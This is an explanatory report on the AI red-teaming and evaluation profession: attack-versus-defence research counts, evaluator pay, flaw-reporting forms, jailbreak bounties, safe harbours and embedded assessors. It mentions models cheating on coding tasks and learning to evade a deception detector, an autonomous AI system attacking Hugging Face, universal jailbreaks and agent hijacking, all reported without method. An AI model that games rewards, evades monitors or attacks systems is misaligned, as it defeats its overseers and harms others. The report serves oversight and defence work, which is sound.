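Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, tried to measure the imbalance directly. Zhang sorted the works cited in 16 review papers on AI security and privacy into attacks, which mainly show how to exploit a vulnerability, and defences, which mainly prevent, detect or limit one. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper.

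Zhang also gives the counts for each review, which show how much the ratio depends on the choice of reviews.

| What is counted | Attack | Defence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 reviews, without duplicates | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| All 16 reviews, with duplicates | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Leaving out the review of black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Leaving out the review of certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
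| Leaving out both | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

(The last three rows include duplicates.) The review of black-box attacks, in which the attacker can send inputs to a model but can't see inside it, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. The review of certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input won't change the model's answer, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Leaving out the black-box review cuts the ratio of attack to defence papers from 1.40 to 1.10, while leaving out the certified robustness review raises it to 1.92.

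The median, which is less sensitive to these extremes, is about 1.8 attack papers cited for each defence paper. Twelve of the 16 reviews cite more attack papers than defence papers (Zhang gives 11 in the text, but the table shows 12). The reviews do cite more attack papers overall, though it is hard to say how many more.

Removing duplicates cut the attack papers by 18% and the defence papers by only 8%, so reviewers are more likely to cite the same attack paper than the same defence paper. This could mean that attack papers more often become landmarks, which would be better evidence of prestige than the number of papers. It could also reflect overlapping subjects, since two of the reviews cover nearly the same attack.

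Zhang also examined broader surveys and reported an average of 2.15 attacks per defence across 15 of them. Averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey cites five attacks per defence and another cites five defences per attack, the average is 2.6 attacks per defence, even though the two imbalances cancel out. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or 1.68 attacks per defence. Zhang's table also lists both counts for a sixteenth survey, on making models forget data, but gives no ratio for it. Including that survey lowers the overall figure to 1.45.

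### Security conferences lean towards attack more than AI conferences do

The cited papers from security venues include 189 attacks and 90 defences, or 2.10 attacks per defence. Those from AI venues include 332 attacks and 297 defences, a ratio of 1.12. Attacks outnumber defences at all four leading security conferences, and USENIX Security has the highest ratio of the four, at 3.50. Defences outnumber attacks at NeurIPS (0.82) and ICML (0.84), two of the largest machine learning conferences. Computer vision is an exception among the AI fields, with ratios from 4.64 to 17 at its three main conferences.

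This suggests that the preference for attack comes partly from the culture of security research, where most Internet Defense Prizes went to people who had found flaws or detected attacks. But the review of certified robustness may explain much of the difference, because researchers publish most of that work at machine learning conferences. Also, nearly all of the reviews come from security venues, so security researchers chose which AI papers to cite.

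Zhang offers several explanations for the imbalance besides the fact that one success is enough to prove an attack works. Each new AI model gives researchers a fresh target, so they can publish an old technique as a new result. Reviewers also accept attacks tested under favourable conditions, but they expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it. For example, some attacks that reconstruct private training data work best when the model learns from one example at a time. University researchers can demonstrate an attack in a laboratory, but they can't easily change a company's product to stop it. Companies that protect their models rarely publish how they do it, so defence may be more common than it appears in the literature.

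One reply is that a young field should study attacks first, because researchers can't defend a system well until they know how it fails, and a premature defence may only create false confidence. Zhang accepts this for some topics but points out that researchers have spent years cataloguing attacks in others, such as adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Zhang argues that a better defence against adversarial examples may now be worth more than another attack. Zhang adds that the gap between attack and defence papers opened around 2016 and widened as the field grew, whereas a temporary gap should have narrowed.

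The first answer is more convincing than the second. Zhang measures the gap as a difference between two counts, and that difference grows with the field even if the ratio stays the same. Language models also arrived during this period and gave researchers a largely new kind of system to explore.

Another objection is that AI companies don't need more papers on defence, because the hard part is getting existing defences into products without making them slower or worse. Zhang concedes that this may be right in some areas, but replies that defences known only inside a company don't help anyone else learn what works. If the objection is right, the main thing AI lacks is patient engineering, like the work Vercel's team did to move old customer deployments onto a protected system. Zhang leaves open how to reward either the research or the engineering.

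Zhang's count is relevant to red teaming because it compares people who make AI systems fail with people who protect them. A separate sorting of papers at three large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, also found more work on red teaming (286 papers since 2019) than on safeguards (199). But Zhang set aside benchmarks and datasets, and the reviews cover little of the research on safety and alignment, so we can learn almost nothing from these ratios about the standing of evaluation or oversight research.

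### Some evaluators have become famous

METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI systems can do without human help. It is best known for a plot of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) calls the plot "widely shared". METR says in its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* that The New York Times called the measure an "obsession" and that governments use it to inform policy.

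TIME's *Beth Barnes* (2026) named METR's founder one of the 100 most influential people in AI. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs another evaluator, Apollo Research, was on the 2025 list. Journalists choose these lists, so they are better evidence of fame than of respect among researchers. METR's plot also became famous for showing that AI was improving quickly, which probably attracts more press coverage than a reassuring result would.

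Evaluation can also pay well. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* advertisement offered $250,000 to $450,000 a year, and more for exceptional people. By comparison, LinkedIn puts the typical American AI job posting at about $177,000. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, offered up to £145,000 in a 2025 *Research Scientist* advertisement preserved by IT Jobs Watch. This included a base salary of £68,770 and a technical talent allowance of £76,230, presumably added because candidates could work for AI companies instead.

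Researchers elsewhere in the public sector can earn far less. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year contract for an offensive security researcher, a job close to red teaming, at £45,505 to £51,465. So pay seems to depend at least as much on the employer as on the kind of work.

Specialists on contract also do less visible evaluation work, writing and checking test questions. Mercor's *Geophysics Expert* job listing offers $80 to $90 an hour for designing tests of AI models on mineral exploration data. The hourly pay is good, but the work comes with little of the job security or public recognition that METR's staff have.

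Job postings related to AI safety, broadly defined, rose by 91% in a year, according to LinkedIn figures quoted in *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a news report by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Its examples include a data scientist on OpenAI's safety team, at up to $325,000, a child-safety analyst at Anthropic and a policy strategist at Google. This is good evidence that companies want to hire for safety, but weaker evidence that they want evaluators in particular.

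### Measurement used to count for less than building models

AI researchers have not always respected the people who collect and prepare data, even though good tests depend on good data. For a paper called *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who worked on AI in India, Africa and the United States. The paper is about data work rather than model testing, but both competed for credit with building a better model.

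In the same year, NeurIPS opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. NeurIPS says such work "often fell outside traditional algorithmic research papers". Submissions roughly doubled every year until 2024, when they reached 1,820, and then rose to 1,995 in 2025.

A conference can give this work a separate track to honour it or to keep it apart from the main papers. The track's papers are at least formally equal to the others, since NeurIPS (2026) publishes them in the same proceedings and presents them alongside main-track papers. NeurIPS also gave one of its four best-paper awards for 2025 to a paper from the track.

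Some reviewers still neglected datasets and practical impact. When the organisers surveyed 851 authors after choosing the papers for 2025, 25% thought reviews needed to be better, and one of their complaints was that reviewers cared more about new methods than about practical impact. Of the 155 reviewers who answered the survey, 11% had judged a paper without looking at its dataset.

For 2026, NeurIPS renamed the track "Evaluations & Datasets" and declared evaluation a subject of scientific study in its own right. The track explicitly welcomes audits, red teaming, negative results and criticism of existing tests, and submissions don't have to outperform earlier work. Evaluators can therefore submit unexciting results to a prestigious venue, though reviewers still have to follow the new policy.

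### Oversight research is growing, but unevenly

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. The share about AI safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking the share about AI ethics. Their definition of AI safety covers aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable models, so these figures include much more than oversight research.

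Silva and Oduro are critical of this growth. They argue that political influence and money have made safety the dominant way of judging AI, and that this draws attention away from harms people already suffer, especially racism against Black people. They found that 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Only 254 papers focused on race, and 55% of these appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers.

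Even if their explanation for this is wrong, the figures are a reason not to treat evaluation as a single occupation. Evaluators who test whether a model treats Black patients worse have more reason to feel overlooked than those who test whether a model can help build a weapon.

Some kinds of oversight research are also much more common than others. Of the papers sorted from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 657 were on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, and 164 were on supervising models that may know more than their supervisors. Only 53 were on monitoring and 9 on control, which tries to limit the damage a model can do even if it is working against its users. Researchers publish a lot of control work outside conferences, so 9 surely understates how much there is. But monitoring again attracts less published work than subjects that promise a discovery.

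Prize committees do notice oversight research. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues name two outstanding papers and five honourable mentions. Both outstanding papers are about diffusion models, which generate text or images. One honourable mention, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, trained language models on coding tasks that encouraged cheating, while a detector looked for signs of deception in their internal activity. Some models deceived openly, and others learned to evade the detector. A strong penalty for triggering the detector reduced the problem if the training also kept the model close to its original behaviour. Another honourable mention went to a method for measuring how much a language model memorises.

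One oversight paper among seven award winners is roughly in line with safety's share of published papers, though a single year's awards can't show a trend. ICML's best position paper prize went to an argument that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. This is a criticism of alignment research, but the judges evidently thought that what alignment researchers build matters.

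### Is there a shortage of people, places or access?

By a rough estimate, 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research. The 2025 total may be too high. Someone from a research centre listed with 25 staff commented on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* that the centre works on a very broad range of topics, including ethics and the humanities.

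Organisations in the field say they can't find enough people. METR's Barnes told Business Insider that the organisation would ideally be many times larger and can raise the money, but can't find the talent. A Chinese report of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), puts METR's staff at 35 and its top advertised salary at $503,000. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) also calls technical talent the bottleneck for safety work and examines whether IT consulting firms could supply more.

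Yet many people want to enter the field. MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. For summer 2026, 2,203 people applied and 126 (5.7%) received offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* An initial screen removed fewer than 10% of applicants as clearly unqualified. Mentors ranked 189 people as candidates they might take, and 63 of those ended up on a waiting list.

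MATS nevertheless describes the field as "talent-constrained". A field can have many applicants and still be short of talent if it has plenty of promising beginners but few people who can lead a project or supervise others. METR can't fill a senior job with someone from the MATS waiting list, and that person can't easily gain experience without a place in the program. MATS has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows, so the supply of mentors probably limits how fast the field can train people. More prestige would bring in more applicants, but MATS already has enough of them.

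AI may not relieve this shortage soon. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

The applications are also some evidence of how people regard the work. MATS says its autumn 2026 fellowship pays $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. Many people who could get a place could presumably earn more elsewhere, so those who apply must value something besides the immediate pay. That could be respect for the work, although a fellowship can also lead to a very well-paid job at an AI company.

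Pay may explain senior people's choices better than prestige does. METR's *Careers* page promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but as a nonprofit METR can't offer shares, while Anthropic, which recently went public, can. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) says that the few people able to design and train the most advanced models have received packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. At METR's top advertised salary, earning $100 million would take about 200 years. A researcher who turns METR down for such an offer may still respect its work as much as anyone does.

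Funding is tighter in some other areas, such as projects that help society withstand harm from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes British government grants for these projects of up to £200,000 each and £4 million in total. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The British grants are a small part of what governments and donors spend, but according to the report, all known investment in such projects is still small compared with private investment in generative AI.

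Outside evaluators also depend on AI companies for access, which neither salaries nor prestige can guarantee. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent other researchers from checking METR's reasoning as Bugtraq's readers could check a hacker's. Donations fund METR, but companies whose models it has assessed have also given it access and free use of their models. A company that disliked a report could restrict that access and make METR's next assessment harder.

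## Have bounties, flaw reports and legal protection worked for AI?

METR can negotiate with the companies whose models it assesses, but most people who notice a dangerous fault in an AI system can't. They are in roughly the position of a hacker before Bugtraq. According to Longpre's *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, they tend to keep quiet because they don't know where to report the fault, email a single company, or post it on social media so that nobody else publishes it first.

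Researchers and AI companies have since tried to copy what worked for software. Their efforts have attracted thousands of new testers and led to some fixes, but the best-paid bounties give testers very little public credit.

### A proposal borrowed from software security

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal by Longpre, Klyman and 32 others, identifies three obstacles: AI has no culture of reporting flaws, few channels for doing so, and no legal protection for outside evaluators. It proposes remedies borrowed from software security. People who find flaws would fill in a standard report, and developers would run disclosure programmes and promise safe harbour to researchers who follow the rules. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel add that bounties should cover safety as well as security, and that a new Disclosure Coordination Center should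 pass each report to every company the flaw affects.

AI needs such a centre because the same flaw often appears in several developers' models. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds such a flaw to report it separately to each organisation. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

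In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre points out that software companies didn't want to hear about security bugs at first either. They changed their minds partly because hackers embarrassed them and CERT began publishing flaws after 45 days, not because someone designed a better form. The proposed centre would also set publication deadlines, and that power might matter more than the standard report.

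### One flaw on its way through the form

The standard report now exists. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems, consulted 49 experts and built a free website for reporting flaws in any AI system. They launched it as a demonstration in July 2026.

Suppose a nurse in Kenya notices that a chatbot sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine when she asks in Swahili. This is a safety flaw, and no hacker is involved. The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If she answered yes to the last question, she would be sent to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. She answers no to all three, so the form skips its questions about attackers.

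She then gives the product, the model and its version, how she accessed it, and her location. Most existing forms identify the system only by the model's name, although a company may offer the same model in several modes and products. She also describes the fault and explains how to reproduce it.

Under the 2025 proposal, the nurse would also report how often the fault appears. If she asks 200 times and gets a dangerous answer 18 times, the rate is 9%, with a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points. An engineer who tries the question once has a 91% chance of seeing a harmless answer and might close the report as a mistake. With the nurse's figure, the engineer knows to try it a few dozen times.

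The form shows her the company's policies so she can point to one the answer breaks. Finally, it suggests recipients. If she names two other chatbots in which she has seen the same fault, it adds their developers. She can also choose incident databases and CERT, which already coordinates repairs among software vendors, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Only six of up to 30 fields are required.

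In July, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly from the site, so the nurse may have to download her report and send it to the others herself. Longpre and colleagues asked security researchers to try early versions using real flaws the researchers had found, and corrected confusing questions. Nobody has yet measured whether the site leads to more reports or faster fixes.

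### Testers still need the companies' permission

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers, lawyers, journalists and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour from lawsuits and account bans. A ban is a more serious threat in AI than in much of software security. Michael Lynn could study a Cisco router without Cisco's help, but most leading AI models run on their developers' computers, so a developer can end a research project by closing an account. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator would reproduce frames from well-known films.

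Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening such bans. The companies' terms of service often forbid reverse engineering and automated data collection, which can cover a lot of ordinary testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that asking a model for harmful answers also breaks developers' usage policies. Testing for a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, therefore requires asking for something forbidden. Many security programmes exclude jailbreaks, so their safe harbours may not protect people who look for jailbreaks.

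The Justice Department's 2022 promise not to prosecute good-faith hackers leaves a similar gap. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the promise doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, so in January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published standard wording for an AI safe harbour. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to sue, to waive some of its terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them.

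The wording is good, but it only helps if companies adopt it. Neither HackerOne's announcement nor CyberScoop's report named a company that had. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but doesn't say it has adopted the wording. Like other safe harbours, it binds only the company that adopts it, so someone testing a shop's chatbot built on another company's model might need both companies to adopt it.

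### Most AI vendors don't ask for reports about AI

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) provides the best evidence on which flaw reports companies accept. The researchers searched for the disclosure policies of 264 vendors from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products and found 168 documents. Two of the researchers sorted the passages about AI by theme. On a trial sample of 100 passages, their agreement scored 0.816, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

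Piao and colleagues found that 96 vendors (36%) had no way to report any flaw. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and some of those did so to exclude them. They counted 46 vendors that took a constructive approach, but eight of these only offered a separate address with no reward. The other 38, or 14% of the sample, clearly accepted at least some AI flaws in their main programme.

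Acceptance depended heavily on the type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Hidden instructions that hijack the model | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

So vendors welcome reports of AI flaws that look like ordinary security flaws or that threaten their own property. They are much less keen on reports of faults in what a model tells people, partly because these faults are hard to define and repair. Most of them would probably not welcome the nurse's report. Yet toxic content and false information made up 47% of the publicly reported incidents involving these vendors. That share may be inflated, since the incidents come largely from news reports, and journalists are more likely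 to notice false statements from a chatbot than a quiet theft of data.

The study measured what companies promise in their policies, which can differ from what they do. For example, the company behind Cursor, a coding tool, had fixed several AI flaws even though its policy never mentioned such flaws. But a researcher can't know in advance whether a company will do this, and may reasonably decide not to spend weeks on something it might reject.

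Two thirds of the vendor policies that mentioned AI contained a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the rest. In total, about 54 vendors, or a fifth of the sample, had one.

### Pay with secrecy, or credit without pay

The largest AI developers pay for reports of some faults in their models' behaviour. They mostly want *universal* jailbreaks, single techniques that work on a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one in 2024. The maximum rose to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* and is $35,000 in the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. The latter is open all year to accepted applicants.

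OpenAI has run shorter contests. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to ten dangerous questions with one prompt. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a public programme for other safety problems, with rewards of up to $7,500 according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Google started a bounty for its AI products in October 2025.

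| Programme | What it covers | Top reward | Can the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Only with permission, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $25,000 | No, under a confidentiality agreement |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets and account abuse, but not jailbreaks | $7,500 | Not stated in the announcement |
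| Google, AI products | Hijacked products and data theft, but not jailbreaks | $30,000 with bonuses | Yes |

OpenAI's maximum bounty for ordinary security flaws, reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, is about 23 times the top reward in its safety programme. But maximums are a poor guide to what people usually earn, and OpenAI's gap isn't typical of the industry. Piao and colleagues found 13 vendors with separate prices for AI flaws. Nine paid more for these than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

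OpenAI's safety programme also requires that a hijacking technique work at least half the time. This saves its staff from investigating flukes, but it can exclude serious flaws. If a malicious web page hijacks one in five of the agents that visit it, an attacker can expect 200 victims from 1,000 visiting agents. The nurse's approach of reporting a measured rate would handle such cases better than a fixed threshold.

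The biggest difference from software bounties is secrecy. Participants in Anthropic's biology programme may say that Anthropic selected them, but not what they found, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Someone who breaks Anthropic's safeguards therefore can't show an employer what they did, whereas Davidson can show exactly what he did to React.

Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks has the opposite terms. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a finding without signing anything, publish it after agreeing on the timing, and report it to other affected companies, but Anthropic doesn't pay. Testers can therefore get money or public credit, depending on the subject, but hardly ever both, whereas software bounties often offer both.

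There is a reasonable case for secrecy here. A jailbreak may work on other companies' models, and one that reveals how to make a biological weapon could do far more damage than a stolen database. But this justifies hiding the prompts and the answers, not the fact that a named person found a serious flaw in a particular month. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms once there is a fix or a deadline has passed. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers. (Both have an interest in this. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself.)

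They also complain that developers judge severity themselves, often by unpublished rules. A developer that advertises its model's resistance to attack has a reason to understate the severity of a finding. Hunters make the same complaint about ordinary bounties, but in those programs a hunter who loses the argument can often publish the flaw and let others judge it.

Researchers outside the bounties have even fewer options. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted proof that the model would explain how to build a chemical weapon. He used the address the company gives for safety problems and received only an automated reply. Google offers a thumbs-down button and a legal complaint form for such content, but neither lets a researcher explain the method. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* does have a form for universal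 jailbreaks related to biological threats, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate the problem when they say there is no safe route outside the bounties. Any company that adds such a form will also have to deal with the machine-written reports that Garland (2026) describes in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*.

### The clearest fix followed a government order

Bounties are also meant to test whether a safeguard works. Anthropic reported that in its 2024 programme, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype that screened requests and answers, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. This is evidence that the prototype was hard to break, though the reward was modest, since one top prize of $15,000 spread over 3,000 hours comes to $5 an hour.

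Claude Fable 5 shows how much a bounty's choice of target matters. Before its release in June 2026, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on it in another bounty and found no universal jailbreak, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Days after the launch, the US government shut down access because of an alleged jailbreak that worked only on a narrow range of cybersecurity tasks. The bounty result may still have been accurate, since it concerned only universal jailbreaks.

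Anthropic restored the model at the start of July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. A company can evidently block most uses of a specific jailbreak within weeks when it has a strong enough reason. Anthropic opened its cybersecurity reporting channel in the same period, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the channel's generous terms to outside pressure.

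OpenAI's ordinary security bounty has a longer record, with 409 rewarded reports since April 2023, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty to Catch AI Abuse*. No comparable record is public for faults in models' behaviour, partly because of the confidentiality agreements, so it is impossible to say how many fixes the safety bounties have produced.

### No catalogue gives AI flaws the status of a CVE

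CVE covers some flaws in AI products. In 2025 Microsoft issued CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could have let an outsider extract a company's data. The researchers who found it have a public record much like Davidson's. But the nurse's discovery wouldn't qualify for a CVE, because the chatbot broke no security rule.

Two other catalogues come closer to fitting her case. The AI Incident Database held 1,130 numbered incidents in December 2024. It accepts reports of hazards that haven't hurt anyone yet. But it depends heavily on press coverage, so a researcher who gets a fault fixed before it does harm is unlikely to appear in it. The AI Vulnerability Database is more like CVE because it gives identifiers to the flaws themselves.

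Neither has the company participation that made CVE valuable to finders. In CVE, the companies at fault often confirm the flaws themselves. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. The large developers have agreed to share information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders can't see how much they do. FLARE-AI won't fill the gap by itself because it doesn't store reports. The nurse gets a file to download, and whether her name ever appears in public depends on whoever receives it.

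Companies have made more progress on rating severity. Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It adds up four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could discover it. Reviewers can raise the total but not lower it, which makes it harder for a company to play down a finding.

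The scale measures how dangerous a jailbreak is, and it would be a bad measure of the finder's achievement. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find, or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, because a jailbreak is less dangerous when it is hard to find or kept secret. But companies that used the scale to set rewards or rank researchers would penalise skill and discretion. The score can also fall over time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in 2021 but would score zero today, because any scanner can now find the flaw.

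### Contests brought in the most people

Public contests have been better than bounties at attracting newcomers. Twitter ran an early one in 2021, offering $3,500 for the best demonstration of bias in the program that cropped photos on its site. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won by showing that it favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Twitter announced the winners at DEF CON, which gave them public credit. Twitter had already largely stopped cropping photos automatically, so there was little left to fix. It never repeated the contest, and it dismissed most of the team behind it after Elon Musk bought the company.

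Rumman Chowdhury, who had led that team, helped to organise a much larger exercise at DEF CON in 2023. Over one weekend, 2,244 people tested language models from eight companies. The organisers brought in community-college students from around the United States, which drew in many people besides the usual hackers. The organisers later published the results, but the companies said little publicly about what they had fixed.

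A smaller contest at DEF CON in 2024 dealt with that problem. The Allen Institute for AI invited 495 hackers to test OLMo, its open language model, and paid those who showed that the model's documentation needed correcting, so a valid report could lead to a definite change even if nobody knew how to fix the model. The people who later built FLARE-AI used the event to test their ideas about flaw reporting.

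In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, 339 people sent more than 300,000 messages in a week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* says that four teams shared $55,000, one of them for a universal jailbreak. The earlier programme had not produced a universal jailbreak in two months, but the public challenge used a different version of the safeguards and was easier to join. Later that year, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules in a contest run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and the organisers used some of them to build a test for later models, much as Vercel's staff did with each bypass of their firewall.

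These numbers show that many people will try to break an AI system when invited to compete, but not how many kept doing this work afterwards. A weekend at DEF CON requires far less commitment than a career in red teaming, and no organiser seems to have published a follow-up on what participants did next.

The best-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, became famous by posting jailbreaks on X, often within hours of a model's release. TIME put Pliny on the same 2025 list of influential people as Marius Hobbhahn. A talented newcomer who compares that recognition with the terms of a confidential bounty might well choose to post, even if the bounty would do more to get the flaw fixed.

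## Can required audits and guaranteed access make AI evaluation a secure profession?

For evaluation to become a secure profession, evaluators would need steady demand for their work, access, agreed standards, independence from the companies they assess, and the right to publish. Pliny can publish a jailbreak within hours using only an account, but an evaluator who wants to know how a model behaved during training needs the developer's records, and the developer can set conditions for sharing them. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI granted much more access than before. However, they did so voluntarily, they choose the evaluators, and they can still remove evidence from the reports.

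### Why evaluators want a desk inside the company

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company before anyone outside has used it. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of the model, and an outsider can't learn about those procedures by questioning the model.

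The proposed answer is the *embedded assessor*, an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. Apollo does this kind of work and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound.

### Anthropic opened more doors than OpenAI

Anthropic has made the most generous arrangement so far, giving a team from METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) details the terms. Six METR employees get company equipment, workspace and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and, in most cases, the design of its models. It encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk.

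Anthropic's other evaluators get less information and weaker rights to publish, though they can still learn a lot. SecureBio, an outside group that studies biological threats, reviewed part of an earlier risk report. It received the unedited report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised assessors employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors with separate tasks. Apollo is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. Goodfire is examining what happens inside the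 models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people; Anthropic has promised ongoing access | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Most of what Anthropic's risk team can see | A separate, narrower scope for each assessor |
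| Talking to staff | Encouraged | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who aren't on an approved list |
| Redaction | Only in set categories, but Anthropic decides what falls into them | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| Money | METR relies on donations | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.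 That may happen, since Transluce intends to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the two sides haven't settled the details.

### A company can't veto the report, but it can thin it out

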